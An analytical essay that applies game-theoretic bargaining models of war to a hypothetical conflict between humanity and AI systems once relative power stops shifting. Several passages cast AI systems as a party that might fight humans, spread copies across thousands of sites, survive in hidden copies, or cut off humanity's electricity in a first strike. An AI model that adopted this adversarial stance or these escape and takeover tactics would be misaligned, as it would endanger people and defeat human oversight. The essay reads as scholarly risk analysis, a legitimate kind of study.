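# Which causes of conflict and renegotiation survive once relative power stops shifting between humans and AI

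## The bargaining model of war and what it means for power to stop shifting

The bargaining model of war is a way to explain why states and armed groups fight, and most game-theoretic work on war now starts from it. In the model, two sides want the same goods. In most of the literature the good is territory, but it could also be money, energy or the right to decide something. The two sides can agree on a division, or one of them can try to take everything by force. Fighting is wasteful, so both have a reason to agree, and the question is why they sometimes don't.

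Some writers on AI have applied the model to humanity and AI systems. A large part of their worry is that if AI systems keep getting stronger, a deal that suits them today will stop suiting them later, and humans can see that coming. But growth may end some day. Suppose it does, and neither side gains on the other any more. Whether the settlement at that point (the division that both sides live with instead of fighting) would last depends on what else, apart from shifting power, can break it or lead to its renegotiation, meaning a change in its terms with or without fighting.

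### Why fighting is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that wars are destructive yet keep happening. Suppose two states fight over a province and one of them ends up with two thirds of it. Both would have done better to draw the border there before fighting, because they would have kept everything the war destroyed. This is true even if the winner thinks the war was worth it. So before a war, both sides can gain from a deal, and a good explanation of the war has to show what kept them from making one.

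Two popular explanations of war don't explain why states fight instead of settling. The first is that no world government exists to stop them from using force. That is true, but it gives no reason to choose war when both sides lose something by fighting. The second is that each side expected to gain more from war than it would lose. That can be true even when both sides would prefer some division to fighting, as the arithmetic shows.

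Set the value of all the disputed goods at 1. If the sides fight, the first party wins with probability p and takes everything that survives; otherwise the second party does. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the goods. The first party can therefore expect p(1 − d) from fighting and the second party (1 − p)(1 − d). (This is the notation of Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*; Fearon subtracts a separate cost for each side, which comes to much the same thing.)

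Suppose a settlement gives the first party a share x and the second party 1 − x. The first party prefers this to war if x is more than p(1 − d). The second party prefers it if 1 − x is more than (1 − p)(1 − d), which rearranges to x being less than p(1 − d) + d. Both sides prefer any x between these two limits to war. This bargaining range has width d, the amount that fighting would destroy.

If the odds are even and war destroys a tenth of the goods (p = 0.5 and d = 0.1), each side expects 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from fighting. Peace saves the 0.1 that war would destroy, so both sides do at least as well by accepting any split that gives the first party between 0.45 and 0.55. At either end of that range, one side is indifferent between the split and war. The table compares this case with three others.

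| p | d | First party expects from war | Second party expects from war | First-party shares that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.989 to 0.990 |

A weak party can live in peace with a strong one, though on poor terms, because a change in p moves the range without changing its width. The case with d = 0.4 is Fearon's own example in different units. Two people have $100 to divide, and each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31 to fighting.

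The model's first answer is that a settlement reopens when one party expects more from war than it currently holds. Suppose p = 0.5 and d = 0.1 but the first party holds only 0.3. It expects 0.45 from war, so it would rather fight than keep what it has. The second party also expects 0.45 from war, so it prefers to raise the first party's share to 0.45 and keep 0.55. Powell shows that this holds however large the necessary concession is, because the side that concedes always keeps the d that fighting would have destroyed. When both sides have complete information (they know everything relevant about each other's strength, costs and aims) and ignore the future, a dissatisfied party brings about renegotiation without war.

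If the first party already holds 0.5, however, the split does not change. The first party could demand 0.52 and threaten to fight, but fighting is worth only 0.45 to it, so the second party has no reason to believe the threat. At d = 0.1, an even split survives any p between about 0.44 and 0.56. A settlement can therefore survive small changes in power, and how large a change it can survive depends on where it lies in the bargaining range.

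Fearon needs three assumptions to guarantee that the bargaining range exists. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about what it is. Neither side may be risk-seeking, meaning that it prefers a coin flip for everything to a guaranteed half. The goods must be divisible finely enough that some division falls inside the range. He considers all three fairly undemanding, but names Hitler as a possible exception to the second.

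### Why deals fail anyway

If a range exists, something has to keep the two sides from settling within it. Fearon offers three explanations.

The first is private information. A side knows more about its own strength or resolve than the other does, and it has reason to exaggerate or hide them to get better terms. The other side can't simply take its word, so it risks either offering more than it needs to or offering so little that war follows.

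Commitment problems arise when both sides would prefer some agreement to fighting, but at least one of them would have reason to break it later and no court or police force above them can enforce it. Fearon's cases are a large advantage from striking first, a coming shift in power, and a stake, such as high ground, that makes whoever holds it stronger.

Stakes are indivisible when dividing them would ruin them for the parties, so the few possible outcomes may all fall outside the bargaining range. Fearon's example is which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He finds this explanation for war less compelling than the others because side payments, taking turns or drawing lots could in principle produce intermediate outcomes.

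Shifting power is one source of commitment problems in the theory, though a central one. Powell traces all three of Fearon's commitment cases to shifts in power that are too large and too fast for the gains from peace to offset, which is why an end to the shifts looks promising.

Irreconcilable values are a fourth candidate, which is not on Fearon's list because his assumptions exclude it. In his model each side cares only about the size of its own share, and nobody enjoys fighting for its own sake. Values are irreconcilable in the sense meant here when one side objects to what the other does with its own share, refuses to trade certain things, or wants the other harmed. Suppose AI systems hold half of the disputed goods and use them to create minds which, in the eyes of most humans, they then mistreat. Humans who care enough about this may prefer war to an even split, although the numbers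 above put an even split comfortably inside the range. States have had quarrels of this sort too. It seems unwise to assume that they won't arise between humans and AI systems, which needn't share a biology or an upbringing.

### Who the parties are

From here on, the two parties are humanity and AI systems, each treated for now as a single bargainer with one set of aims. The arithmetic is the same whichever of them is "first".

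In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that war between AI and humanity is a serious risk. His argument concerns future AI systems with three features: their goals conflict with human goals, they can reason strategically about what others will do, and they have roughly human-level power. The AI side could be a single very capable agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a union, corporation or government of different AI systems, provided that its members can act together well enough to sustain a violent conflict.

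He leaves out systems vastly stronger than humanity because, as with people stepping on anthills, the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting, and the model stops being of interest. In the last row of the table, where p = 0.99 and d = 0.001, a bargaining range still exists, but it is a thousandth wide, and peace leaves the weaker side with about one per cent of the goods. So power can stop shifting while remaining so unequal that a settlement is worth very little to the weaker party.

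Fearon acknowledges that treating each side as one bargainer is a simplification. He says that a more accurate name for his subject would be "rational unitary-actor explanations", and he sets aside wars that leaders start because they get the benefits while other people die. Powell describes a related case in which factions within one state can't commit to a division among themselves and end up in a war that a united state would have avoided. Humanity has many factions. AI systems may have fewer if many of them are copies of one another, or they may have more.

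### Four things that could stop changing

Power is still shifting. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of task leading models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated a slower doubling time of about four months. Even at that rate, constant power is a hypothesis about some later time.

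The natural candidate for that later time is technological maturity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the state in which a civilisation has reached nearly all the capabilities that are physically possible, so that capability growth has ended. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) studies how long institutions could last once AI matches human abilities. It uses a narrower definition, under which a civilisation is mature once it has made all the inventions that could cause large shifts in power.

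Even on the narrow version, maturity only takes away shifts that come from inventing things. "Power has stopped shifting" can mean at least four different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- the best available technology has stopped improving;
- the two sides' resources keep the same ratio;
- each side's payoff from fighting stays constant;
- both sides know that it is constant, and will remain so.

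Suppose technology has stopped improving, both sides have all of it, and they start with equal resources. Let each side's chance of winning a war equal its share of total resources. The first party reinvests more, so its resources grow by 4 per cent a year and the second party's by 2 per cent. After 35 years the first party has about twice as much as the second. Its chance of winning is now about two thirds, it expects about 0.6 from war after the costs of fighting, and the bargaining range has moved from 0.45–0.55 to about 0.6–0.7. The even split that both sides once accepted is now outside the range, even though technology has not changed.

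A fixed ratio of resources doesn't guarantee constant payoffs either, since the sides can use their resources differently. For example, both could stay equally rich while the AI systems spend their resources on keeping copies of themselves at thousands of sites and humanity spends its resources on comfort. Even with old technology, the copies make the AI systems harder to defeat. If this raises their chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, their payoff from fighting rises to 0.54, which is more than they would get from an even split.

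The payoffs from war can also change while the odds of winning stay the same. Goldstein equates power with p, the chance of victory, which is convenient but leaves out d, the share of the goods that war would destroy. Suppose that share is 30 per cent. With even odds, each side expects 0.35 from fighting, so a settlement that gives the first party 0.4 is stable. Now suppose both sides build better shelters, and war would destroy only 10 per cent. The odds are still even, but the first party expects 0.45 from war, so it has reason to reopen the settlement.

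Finally, payoffs can be constant without the parties knowing it. Suppose each side's true payoff from fighting stays at 0.45 forever, but each believes its own chance of winning is 0.6. Each then expects 0.54 from fighting, for a total of 1.08, so no division of 1 will satisfy both. A mistake about the future can do similar harm. Suppose both sides agree that the odds are even today, but the second party wrongly expects the first party's chance of winning to rise to 0.8 and stay there. The second party then expects no more than 0.28 in any later settlement, so if it is patient, fighting now for 0.45 looks better.

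Technological maturity isn't strictly necessary for payoffs to stay constant. They could stay constant while technology is still advancing rapidly, if each improvement reached both sides at once and helped attackers and defenders equally. Maturity gets the attention because it is hard to see what would bring this about.

Finnveden and colleagues also treat maturity as only one condition for stability. They write more about values than power, and suggest that the world's values might stabilize by default if maturity came together with human immortality, an inexpensive and reliable way to give AI systems any chosen goal, and AI systems that are equally good at gaining resources and influence whatever their final goals. The last condition bears directly on power, because where it fails, systems with some goals will outgrow systems with others, and the balance between the two sides can keep shifting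 long after the last invention.

The parties' aims may also change. According to the description of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), human nature becomes "entirely malleable" at technological maturity. People who can rewrite what they want could come to dislike a settlement they once accepted, even if no one's strength has changed.

Constant power here means that each side's payoff from fighting stays the same over time. This is a stricter condition than technology no longer improving or the ratio of resources staying fixed. It does not imply complete information, because two sides can have constant power and still misjudge that power or what the other side wants.

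## Formal models: which commitment problems remain when power is constant

In the bargaining model, two fully informed sides don't fight if they care only about the present, but they may if they also care about the future. A deal that is good today can be worth little if the other side will soon be strong enough to dictate a new one. Powell worked out how large the shift in power must be to cause fighting.

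### How large a shift leads to war

In his set-up, the disputed goods yield a benefit worth 1 in every period, which the two sides divide each time. They can agree on today's division but can't bind themselves to later ones. Either side can fight in any period. The winner then keeps the whole benefit for good, minus the fraction d that the fighting destroyed, and the loser gets nothing. A payoff next period is worth δ (the discount factor) times the same payoff today, so the whole stream is worth B = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

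Write M1(t) for what the first party can secure by fighting in period t, and M2(t) for what the second party can secure. Suppose the first party is weak now but will be stronger in the next period. To keep the second party from attacking while it has the upper hand, the first party must offer it at least M2(t). Today it can hand over everything, which is worth 1. But it can't credibly promise to live on less than M1(t + 1) from tomorrow, since it could then get that much by fighting. So from the next period on the second party can count on at most B − M1(t + 1), discounted by δ. If this and today's 1 together come to less than M2(t), the second party attacks. Since 1 + δB equals B, that rearranges to

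δM1(t + 1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)]

The left side is the growth, from one period to the next, in what the first party can get by fighting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total value of peace minus the total the two sides could get by fighting. War follows when the growth in a single period is larger than the surplus.

Suppose the parties are dividing something worth 1 per period, fighting destroys a fraction d of it, and δ is the discount factor. A party that wins with probability p can secure p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) by fighting, and the surplus from avoiding a fight is d/(1 − δ). If p rises by Δ and then stays constant, and both parties are patient (δ close to 1), the condition for fighting simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d. At d = 0.1, a rise in p of more than about 0.111 in one period is enough to meet it.

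Suppose the first party's power will rise from 0.3 to 0.6 after the first period. The second party expects 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 per period from attacking now. If it waits, the first party will be able to get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 by fighting, which leaves the second party at most 0.46 per period from then on. Even if the first party offers it everything in the first period, the second party gets at least 0.17 less in every later period than it would by attacking. At δ = 0.9, it would average about 0.51 by waiting, so it attacks. The same is true at any δ above roughly 0.69, while a less patient party would accept the offer and keep the peace.

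Baliga and Sjöström (2024) prove in *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory, that no series of one-period deals can keep the peace when such a shift in power is coming, if the parties are patient enough and each side can start a war in any period. This holds no matter who makes the offers. The rising side could pay more up front if it borrowed from a third party, but it couldn't commit to repaying the loan. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who value the future cooperate because each can punish the other later. Patience doesn't help here because war eliminates the loser, and a patient party cares more about the permanent prize than about the one-time losses from fighting. Experimenters have also tested the prediction about shifting power on people in the laboratory.

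### What constant payoffs rule out

If each side's payoff from fighting is the same in every period, the left side of Powell's condition is −(1 − δ)M1, which can't be positive. The right side, d/(1 − δ), is positive whenever fighting destroys anything. So the condition can't hold, whatever the balance of strength and however patient the parties are.

A peaceful arrangement is also easy to find because, as Baliga and Sjöström point out, the two sides can divide the goods in proportion to their strength. If p = 0.7, the first party takes 0.7 and would expect 0.63 from war, while the second takes 0.3 and would expect 0.27. Neither wants to attack in any period, so the division holds without a treaty. Their result requires that both sides know the balance of power and that neither gains by striking first.

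The payoffs have to be constant, not merely free of any trend. Suppose p alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. When p is 0.4, the second party expects 0.54 from attacking. If it waits, the first party will be able to secure 0.54 in the next period, leaving the second party with no more than 0.46. The shift of 0.2 is well over the 0.111 that suffices, so patient parties fight even though technology never changes and the odds are even on average. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain some revolutions in roughly this way, as Baliga and Sjöström recount. At times the poor could overthrow the rich. The rich promise to treat them well in future, but the poor don't believe it because their chance to do so will pass.

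Even when payoffs really are constant, Powell's condition is sufficient for fighting but, as he presents it, its failure does not guarantee peace. For example, suppose p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in ten steps of 0.03, so that no single step comes near 0.111. At δ = 0.99, the second party would get 0.63 per period by attacking at once. It would therefore rather fight than wait, since waiting would average only about 0.51 even if it received everything until the last step.

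### Renegotiation without war

Some changes in power are too small to cause a war but large enough to change the terms. A division that gives the first party x stands as long as p stays between (x − d)/(1 − d) and x/(1 − d). For an even split with d = 0.1, these limits are about 0.44 and 0.56. The width of this band is d/(1 − d) for any x, or 0.111 at d = 0.1, which is also the size of the one-period shift that makes patient parties fight.

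Suppose p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and everyone expects it to stay there, so the second party raises the first party's share to 0.54. The new division holds for any p between about 0.489 and 0.6. Because p is already at the top of that range, any further rise reopens the division, but p would have to fall by more than 0.111 before the second party could credibly demand anything back. If power drifts in one direction, a settlement may therefore last a long time without changes and then need constant small adjustments until the drift stops.

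All this assumes that a side that wants new terms must either get the other's consent or start a war. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996), the first party instead takes a share in each period, as a state might by moving its troops forward, and the second party must accept this or go to war to reverse it. Suppose power is constant, with p = 0.5 and war costing each side 0.05 per period (which matches d = 0.1 at even odds). The first party takes 0.55, the most the second party will accept, and takes the same in every later period, so there is one renegotiation and no war. Fearon conjectures that if both sides had to agree to any change, every division that neither side would fight to overturn would last.

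Constant power removes most of the commitment problem, but peace also depends on assumptions that have little to do with growth: that neither side gains by moving first, that the terms of the settlement don't change either side's strength, that keeping the peace uses no resources, that each side acts as a single decision-maker, and that both expect peace. If any of these fails, fully informed parties may fight even when technology has long since stopped advancing.

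### First-strike advantages

Suppose party A wins a war against party B with probability p if neither strikes first, war destroys a fraction d of the prize they are dividing, and striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning by f. A then accepts a share x only if x is at least (p + f)(1 − d), and B accepts the remainder only if it is at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). With p = 0.5, d = 0.1 and f = 0.1, each side expects 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the prize from striking first. These shares add up to 1.08, so no division satisfies both.

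In general, the advantage narrows the bargaining range by 2f(1 − d), and the range disappears once 2f(1 − d) is greater than d. At d = 0.1, this happens when f exceeds about 0.056. At f = 0.05, the range has already shrunk from 0.45–0.55 to 0.495–0.505, so a settlement at 0.52 is no longer safe.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage creates the same problem as a shift in power, but within a single exchange. A side that negotiates gives up its chance to strike first and gives that chance to the other side. This raises the other side's probability of winning by 2f, where f is the first-strike advantage, and war follows if the increase is too large for the surplus to offset. Less patient parties need a larger advantage before they fight. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and even odds, war follows only when f is above about 0.085.

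Whether power counts as constant here is partly a matter of definition. The numbers p, d and f never change, but what a side can get by fighting depends on whether it moves first. Either way, the end of growth does not remove the problem. Humans and AI systems could have finished technology and equal resources, yet whichever side acted first could cut off the other's electricity or communications. The two sides could reduce f by spreading out their power plants and data centres or keeping their forces further apart. If this lowered f from 0.1 to 0.04, divisions between 0.486 and 0.514 would again be safe.

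Powell treats a war as one draw of a lottery, and the advantage of surprise lasts throughout. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) treats a war as a series of battles, and surprise helps in only one of them. Two sides with limited resources dispute a prize. In each period they bargain over everything they have, then simultaneously decide whether to attack. A battle uses up resources on both sides and may cause one of them to collapse. If only one side attacks, only the surprised side can collapse. The sides can settle before any battle, but either can immediately break the settlement and fight with whatever it has just received.

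Peace in this model depends on each side's threat to answer a surprise attack with a long and ruinous war. But both sides would settle as soon as they could, so neither can credibly threaten to fight for longer than it must. An attacker can therefore expect a short war, and deterrence fails. As the fighting gradually uses up both sides' resources, there is less to gain from continuing, the threats become believable and a settlement can hold. By then their losses may have exceeded the value of the prize, leaving both sides worse off than when they started.

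Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that large, rapid shifts in power are necessary for this kind of war but not sufficient. A big advantage in one battle may not tempt a side to fight if its opponent can make the whole war long enough. Near the end of a war, however, the temptation can be overwhelming. If one side has resources for only one more battle, the stronger side fights on whenever its chance of winning outright, multiplied by what would be left, is greater than what the battle would destroy. If the battle would destroy a tenth of everything, any chance better than one in nine is enough.

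The model addresses an objection to commitment problems as an explanation of war. If neither side can trust the other before the war, it isn't clear why they could afterwards, unless one of them no longer exists. Yet by the paper's count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. In the model, fighting removes the incentive to attack by surprise, so the two sides can restore a settlement that broke down for this reason, though they have less left to divide.

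### Concessions that make the other side stronger

Some of the goods that two sides fight over are also sources of strength. A state that gives up a mountain range loses land and also becomes harder to defend. For humans and AI systems, the equivalent might be chip factories, power stations or control over a military network. Even after technology stops advancing, handing over such a good changes p, and the side that receives it may use its new strength to demand more.

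Fearon proves that the sides never fight in this situation as long as p changes smoothly with what each side holds and the goods are finely divisible, even though the growing side can't promise to stop. The other side gives way slice by slice, because each slice is small enough that it prefers another period of peace, in a slightly weaker position, to war.

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the goods, the first party picks the division in every period, δ is 0.9 and war again costs each side 0.05 per period. Starting from an even split, the first party takes an extra 0.005 each period. If power stayed constant whatever the division, the first party would move to a share of 0.55 immediately and stop there. Here it reaches 0.55 after ten periods and continues, and after about a hundred periods the second party has nothing left, without any war.

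Where this process ends depends on how steeply strength rises with holdings. If an extra tenth of the goods adds only 0.05 to a side's chance of winning, the same first party stops at 0.6, because the second party's strength falls more slowly than its share and fighting becomes increasingly attractive to it. Fearon calls this defence dominance. If an extra tenth adds 0.2 (offence dominance), whichever side starts clearly ahead ends up with everything or nearly everything. These two patterns hold for almost any bargaining procedure that lets both sides fight in each period, provided that the division keeps moving in one direction. Who makes the offers matters this much only in the intermediate case, where strength equals the share held.

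War becomes possible again if p jumps. For example, a river or mountain pass might give whoever holds it a sudden advantage, and the concession needed to satisfy one side might extend past it. Fearon found that a jump of any size can then cause war between patient parties. He assumed that the dissatisfied side also makes the offers, and under that assumption Powell confirms the result even when fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the goods. A side that makes all the offers already holds the other to the payoff it would get from fighting, so the other has no surplus to absorb a further loss.

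The answer changes if the side that has to give way is the one making the offers. That side then keeps the whole surplus from peace, so it can accept some loss of strength. Powell shows that it will fight only if the jump in power is larger than d/(1 − d). At d = 0.1, handing over a single pass would have to shift p by more than 0.111. He thinks jumps that large are less plausible than small ones. So whether the same territory leads to war could depend on which side is in a position to make demands.

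All of this gives the side making a concession at least one period in which the other can't yet use its gains. Without that delay, even a smooth relation between goods and strength may lead to war. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. In their example, the second party's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the goods, and war costs each side 0.1. If the second party holds a tenth of the goods, it has a 54 per cent chance of winning, so it wants more. Every gain makes it stronger, and it will be content only with two thirds of the goods. The first party would rather fight than give up more than 64 per cent, so they go to war.

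In that example, war is unavoidable if the second party starts with less than a sixth. Halving the total cost of war to 0.1, as in the other examples here, makes war unavoidable if the second party starts with less than half.

Baliga and Sjöström also suggest letting the second party promise peace for one period at a time, or giving it goods that take a period to turn into strength. With either change, the slices work as in Fearon's model.

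Sometimes the settlement itself shifts power. After a war between states, both sides usually keep their armies, but a civil war settlement often requires the rebels to disarm and join civil society, which leaves them unable to enforce the terms. If humans and AI systems share one economy and one legal order, civil war may be the closer parallel, and a settlement that required either side to give up its means of defence would shift power even though growth no longer does.

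This kind of problem arises only when one party is dissatisfied. If the present division already lies inside the bargaining range, nobody has to concede anything. In Fearon's model, when the two sides are equally good at turning goods into strength, neither is dissatisfied if they hold roughly equal shares or if one holds almost everything. War from a jump in power can occur only between those two cases. I would therefore worry about concessions mainly when growth ends, if the division has not caught up with the balance of power by then, or after some other cause has reopened the terms.

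### The running cost of deterrence

The models so far assume that peace requires no spending. In practice, each side may have to spend resources in every period to deter the other from attacking, and a war that eliminated the other side would end this spending permanently. A state may therefore prefer to fight even though it could deter its opponent indefinitely.

Suppose each side has half of the resources and a p = 0.5 chance of winning a war, war destroys d = 0.1 of the resources, and each side must spend 0.08 of the total on arms in every period of peace. Peace gives each side 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42. War gives each side an even chance of having everything that survives and never needing an army again, which is worth 0.45, so both prefer war. Changing the split doesn't help. Peace leaves 0.84 to share, while the two payoffs from fighting add up to 0.9, so at least one side always does better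 by attacking.

Powell's general rule for patient parties is that at least one side prefers war if the two sides' total spending on arms exceeds d. The threshold is lower if a side can gain an edge by secretly arming for an attack, because the loss from suffering such an attack also favors war. In his model the sides choose how much to spend, whereas the 0.08 here is an assumption.

Constant payoffs from fighting do not prevent this. They keep the left side of Powell's condition at or below zero, but the argument in the earlier section on constant payoffs also needed a positive surplus on the right, and arms spending has used it up. So this is the clearest case of a war that could begin while p, d and all the technology stay constant. Both sides would gain from disarming together, which would give each of them 0.5, but neither can commit to doing so, and each would have to trust the other.

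Powell's historical example is a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in 1953. Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that if the cost went on indefinitely it would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment they could choose. The letter is imperfect evidence for a mechanism that works without any shift in power, because Eisenhower was thinking about a Soviet nuclear force that had yet to grow large, and the United States did not attack. But it does show that a leader can seriously consider starting a war to avoid the cost of deterring an enemy indefinitely.

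The argument's weak point is its assumption that victory ends the expense. Suppose the winner still has to spend 0.08 per period guarding against survivors, rebels or rivals within its own ranks. War is then worth half of 0.82, or 0.41, slightly less than the 0.42 from peace. This could matter a good deal between humans and AI systems. Humans might have to stay on guard after winning if software can survive in hidden copies, and AI systems that defeated humanity might still have to guard against one another.

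According to Powell, economists' models of conflict generally include the choice between arms and consumption but no explicit decision to attack, and the reverse is true of political scientists' models. On the economists' side, *Conflict Without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2001) also deals with fully informed parties and how the future matters to them.

How easily any of these problems can break a settlement depends heavily on how destructive war is. The table gives the point at which patient parties begin to fight, for three values of d.

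| Fraction destroyed by war (d) | One-period rise in p | First-strike advantage (f) | Total spending on arms per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.4 |

If war destroys 40% of everything at stake, peace holds through nearly anything short of a collapse, but if it destroys only 1%, a first-strike advantage of half a percentage point is enough to end the peace. Advanced technology could raise this share, d, by making weapons more powerful, or lower it by making them more precise. The level at which d settles may matter as much as whether it settles.

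### Factions inside one side

A settlement between two sides may be good for both and still bad for the people in charge of one of them. In Powell's model, one of a state's two factions is in power and decides whether to fight. Whichever faction is in power must give the other at least a certain fraction of the state's resources to keep it from rebelling. The ruling faction is more likely to stay in power if the state fights and wins than if it settles.

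Let p = 0.5 and d = 0.1 as before, and let the faction out of power receive a fifth of the state's resources. Suppose the ruling faction has a 50 per cent chance of keeping power after a peaceful settlement and an 80 per cent chance after a victory. If the state settles for a share x, the ruling faction expects 0.5x, because it is equally likely to end up with four fifths or one fifth of x. If it fights, it expects about 0.31, so it will accept no settlement below about 0.61. The other side would rather fight than give up more than 0.55. War follows, although any share above 0.45 would have left the state as a whole better off than fighting.

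The faction out of power would pay the rulers to keep the peace, but it can't commit to doing so, because rulers who have lost their hold on the state can't enforce the payment. The shift in power that causes the war therefore happens within one side, while p stays constant. With these numbers, the ruling faction fights only if victory would raise its chance of keeping power from 50 per cent to at least a little under 70 per cent. In Powell's formula, war is also more likely when the state is stronger, when the costs of war are lower, and when control of the state is worth more.

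Governments can still change hands after growth ends. Humans would still have elections, coups and rivalries, and a leader might be politically stronger at home in a war than in peace. AI systems could have the same problem if several kinds of them compete for influence over their side, with selection among variants in place of elections. If they are nearly identical copies with the same aims, none of them would care which one was in charge, and Powell's mechanism would not apply to their side.

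### Several equilibria, and grabs that go wrong

Fully informed parties may also fight because each expects the other to. Fearon mentions a procedure in which both sides announce their demands at the same time, then divide the goods accordingly if the demands are compatible and go to war if they aren't. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, an even split is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own demand. But both sides demanding everything is also an equilibrium. If one side demands everything, the other can avoid war only by asking for nothing, which is worse than the 0.45 it would get from fighting.

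Branislav Slantchev published a richer model of the same general type in 2003. Leventoğlu and Slantchev summarise it as a model in which the fear of settling too early drives the sides into wasteful behaviour. Powell credits Fearon with suggesting coordination failures as a further explanation, but he is not persuaded. In these models, both sides do strictly better in the peaceful equilibrium than in the one with fighting. Powell argues that without a convincing theory of which equilibrium people end up in, the existence of a bad one is at best a weak explanation of why anybody fights.

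I think the objection is a better argument against using these models to explain past wars than for ignoring them. A settlement that has lasted for a while gives both sides good reason to expect peace, so it is probably safer than the models suggest. But a false alarm or a change of leadership could change what each side expects of the other without changing p or d, and with power constant, there would be no underlying change for anyone to detect beforehand.

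Baliga and Sjöström describe a related model that has only one equilibrium, so Powell's objection doesn't apply to it. Each side can try to commit itself to a tough demand, for example by moving soldiers into a disputed area from which they couldn't withdraw without disgrace. Neither side has private information, and neither knows in advance whether its attempt will succeed. If one side succeeds, the other gives in. If both succeed, they are bound to incompatible demands and go to war.

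In a simplified version with the usual numbers, the safe range runs from 0.45 to 0.55, and each side can try to commit itself to 0.55 without lowering its payoff by trying. Each attempt has an even chance of success, and if neither succeeds they split the goods equally. Trying is the better choice whatever the other side does, since success either raises a side's share from 0.5 to 0.55 or replaces a share of 0.45 with a war worth the same 0.45. So both try, and one time in four both succeed and they fight. Each side gets about 0.488 on average, less than the 0.5 it would get if neither tried. The two sides can't easily agree to ban the tactic, because committing to a position is part of how they bargain. This risk can arise even when power is constant and both sides judge it correctly, as long as there is a range of acceptable divisions and some way to make a demand hard to take back. In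 this example, neither side would be the first to try if an attempt lowered its own payoff by more than 0.025.

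## Formal models: private information between parties of constant strength

The commitment problems described so far arise even when both sides know p and d. War can also break out when neither side's strength ever changes, if only one side knows how strong it is.

### A cheap offer and the risk of war

Suppose war destroys a tenth of the goods (d = 0.1) and the first party is either weak (p = 0.4) or strong (p = 0.7). Only the first party knows which. A weak first party expects 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from war and a strong one expects 0.63. The second party makes a single offer, and if the first party refuses it, they fight.

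The second party has only two sensible offers. The first party accepts 0.63 whether it is weak or strong, which leaves the second party 0.37. It accepts 0.36 only if it is weak, which leaves the second party 0.64. If it is strong, it refuses 0.36, and the second party expects 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 from the war. A strong first party would also refuse any offer between the two, and a weak one would have accepted 0.36.

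If the second party thinks its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer is worth 0.455 to it on average and the larger, safe one only 0.37. So it makes the low offer, and war follows half the time. It does the same whenever it thinks the chance of facing a strong opponent is below about 73 per cent. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a larger offer makes peace more likely but leaves less for the side that makes it.

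When the gamble fails, both sides lose. A strong first party would have settled for the 0.63 it expects from war, and the second party would have kept 0.37 instead of 0.27. The first party can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak one would say the same and gain 0.27 if the second party believed it.

The first party's p stays at 0.4 or 0.7 throughout, so this war could happen long after growth has ended, as long as the second party still doesn't know which value is correct. The gamble is more tempting when the two possible values are further apart. If a strong first party had p = 0.45 instead of 0.7, the second party would gamble only when it put the chance of facing a strong party below about 31 per cent.

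### Uncertain costs and uncertain strength

The second party might instead know who would probably win but not how much the war would hurt the first party. Fey and Ramsay show in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that this uncertainty is a much milder problem.

Most models of bargaining before war fix the rules (who makes offers, how many, when a side may attack), and a small change in the rules can overturn the result. Fey and Ramsay avoid this problem by using mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies what any set of rules could achieve when people can lie about what they know. They rely on the revelation principle, a theorem that any equilibrium outcome under one set of rules could also occur under rules where each side is asked to report its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no rules of this kind avoid war, no other way of negotiating does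 either.

In the first case, only the costs of war are uncertain. Let p = 0.5, which both sides know, and let war cost the second party 0.05. War costs the first party 0.05 if it is resolute and 0.25 if it is reluctant. An even split gives each party 0.5, while war gives the second party and a resolute first party 0.45, and a reluctant first party 0.25. An arbitrator could propose the split without knowing either side's costs, and both would accept. In general, every type (possible version of a party) would accept a division of the goods in proportion to a commonly known p.

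The parties may still not choose that procedure. Suppose the second party can make one final offer, and it offers 0.25. A reluctant first party accepts, leaving the second party with 0.75, and a resolute one fights. On average, this gives the second party more than a safe offer of 0.45 if the chance that the first party is resolute is below two thirds. If the chances are even, the second party expects 0.6, compared with 0.5 under the arbitrator. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no other arrangement could give the side making the final offer more, so that side has a reason to turn the arbitrator down.

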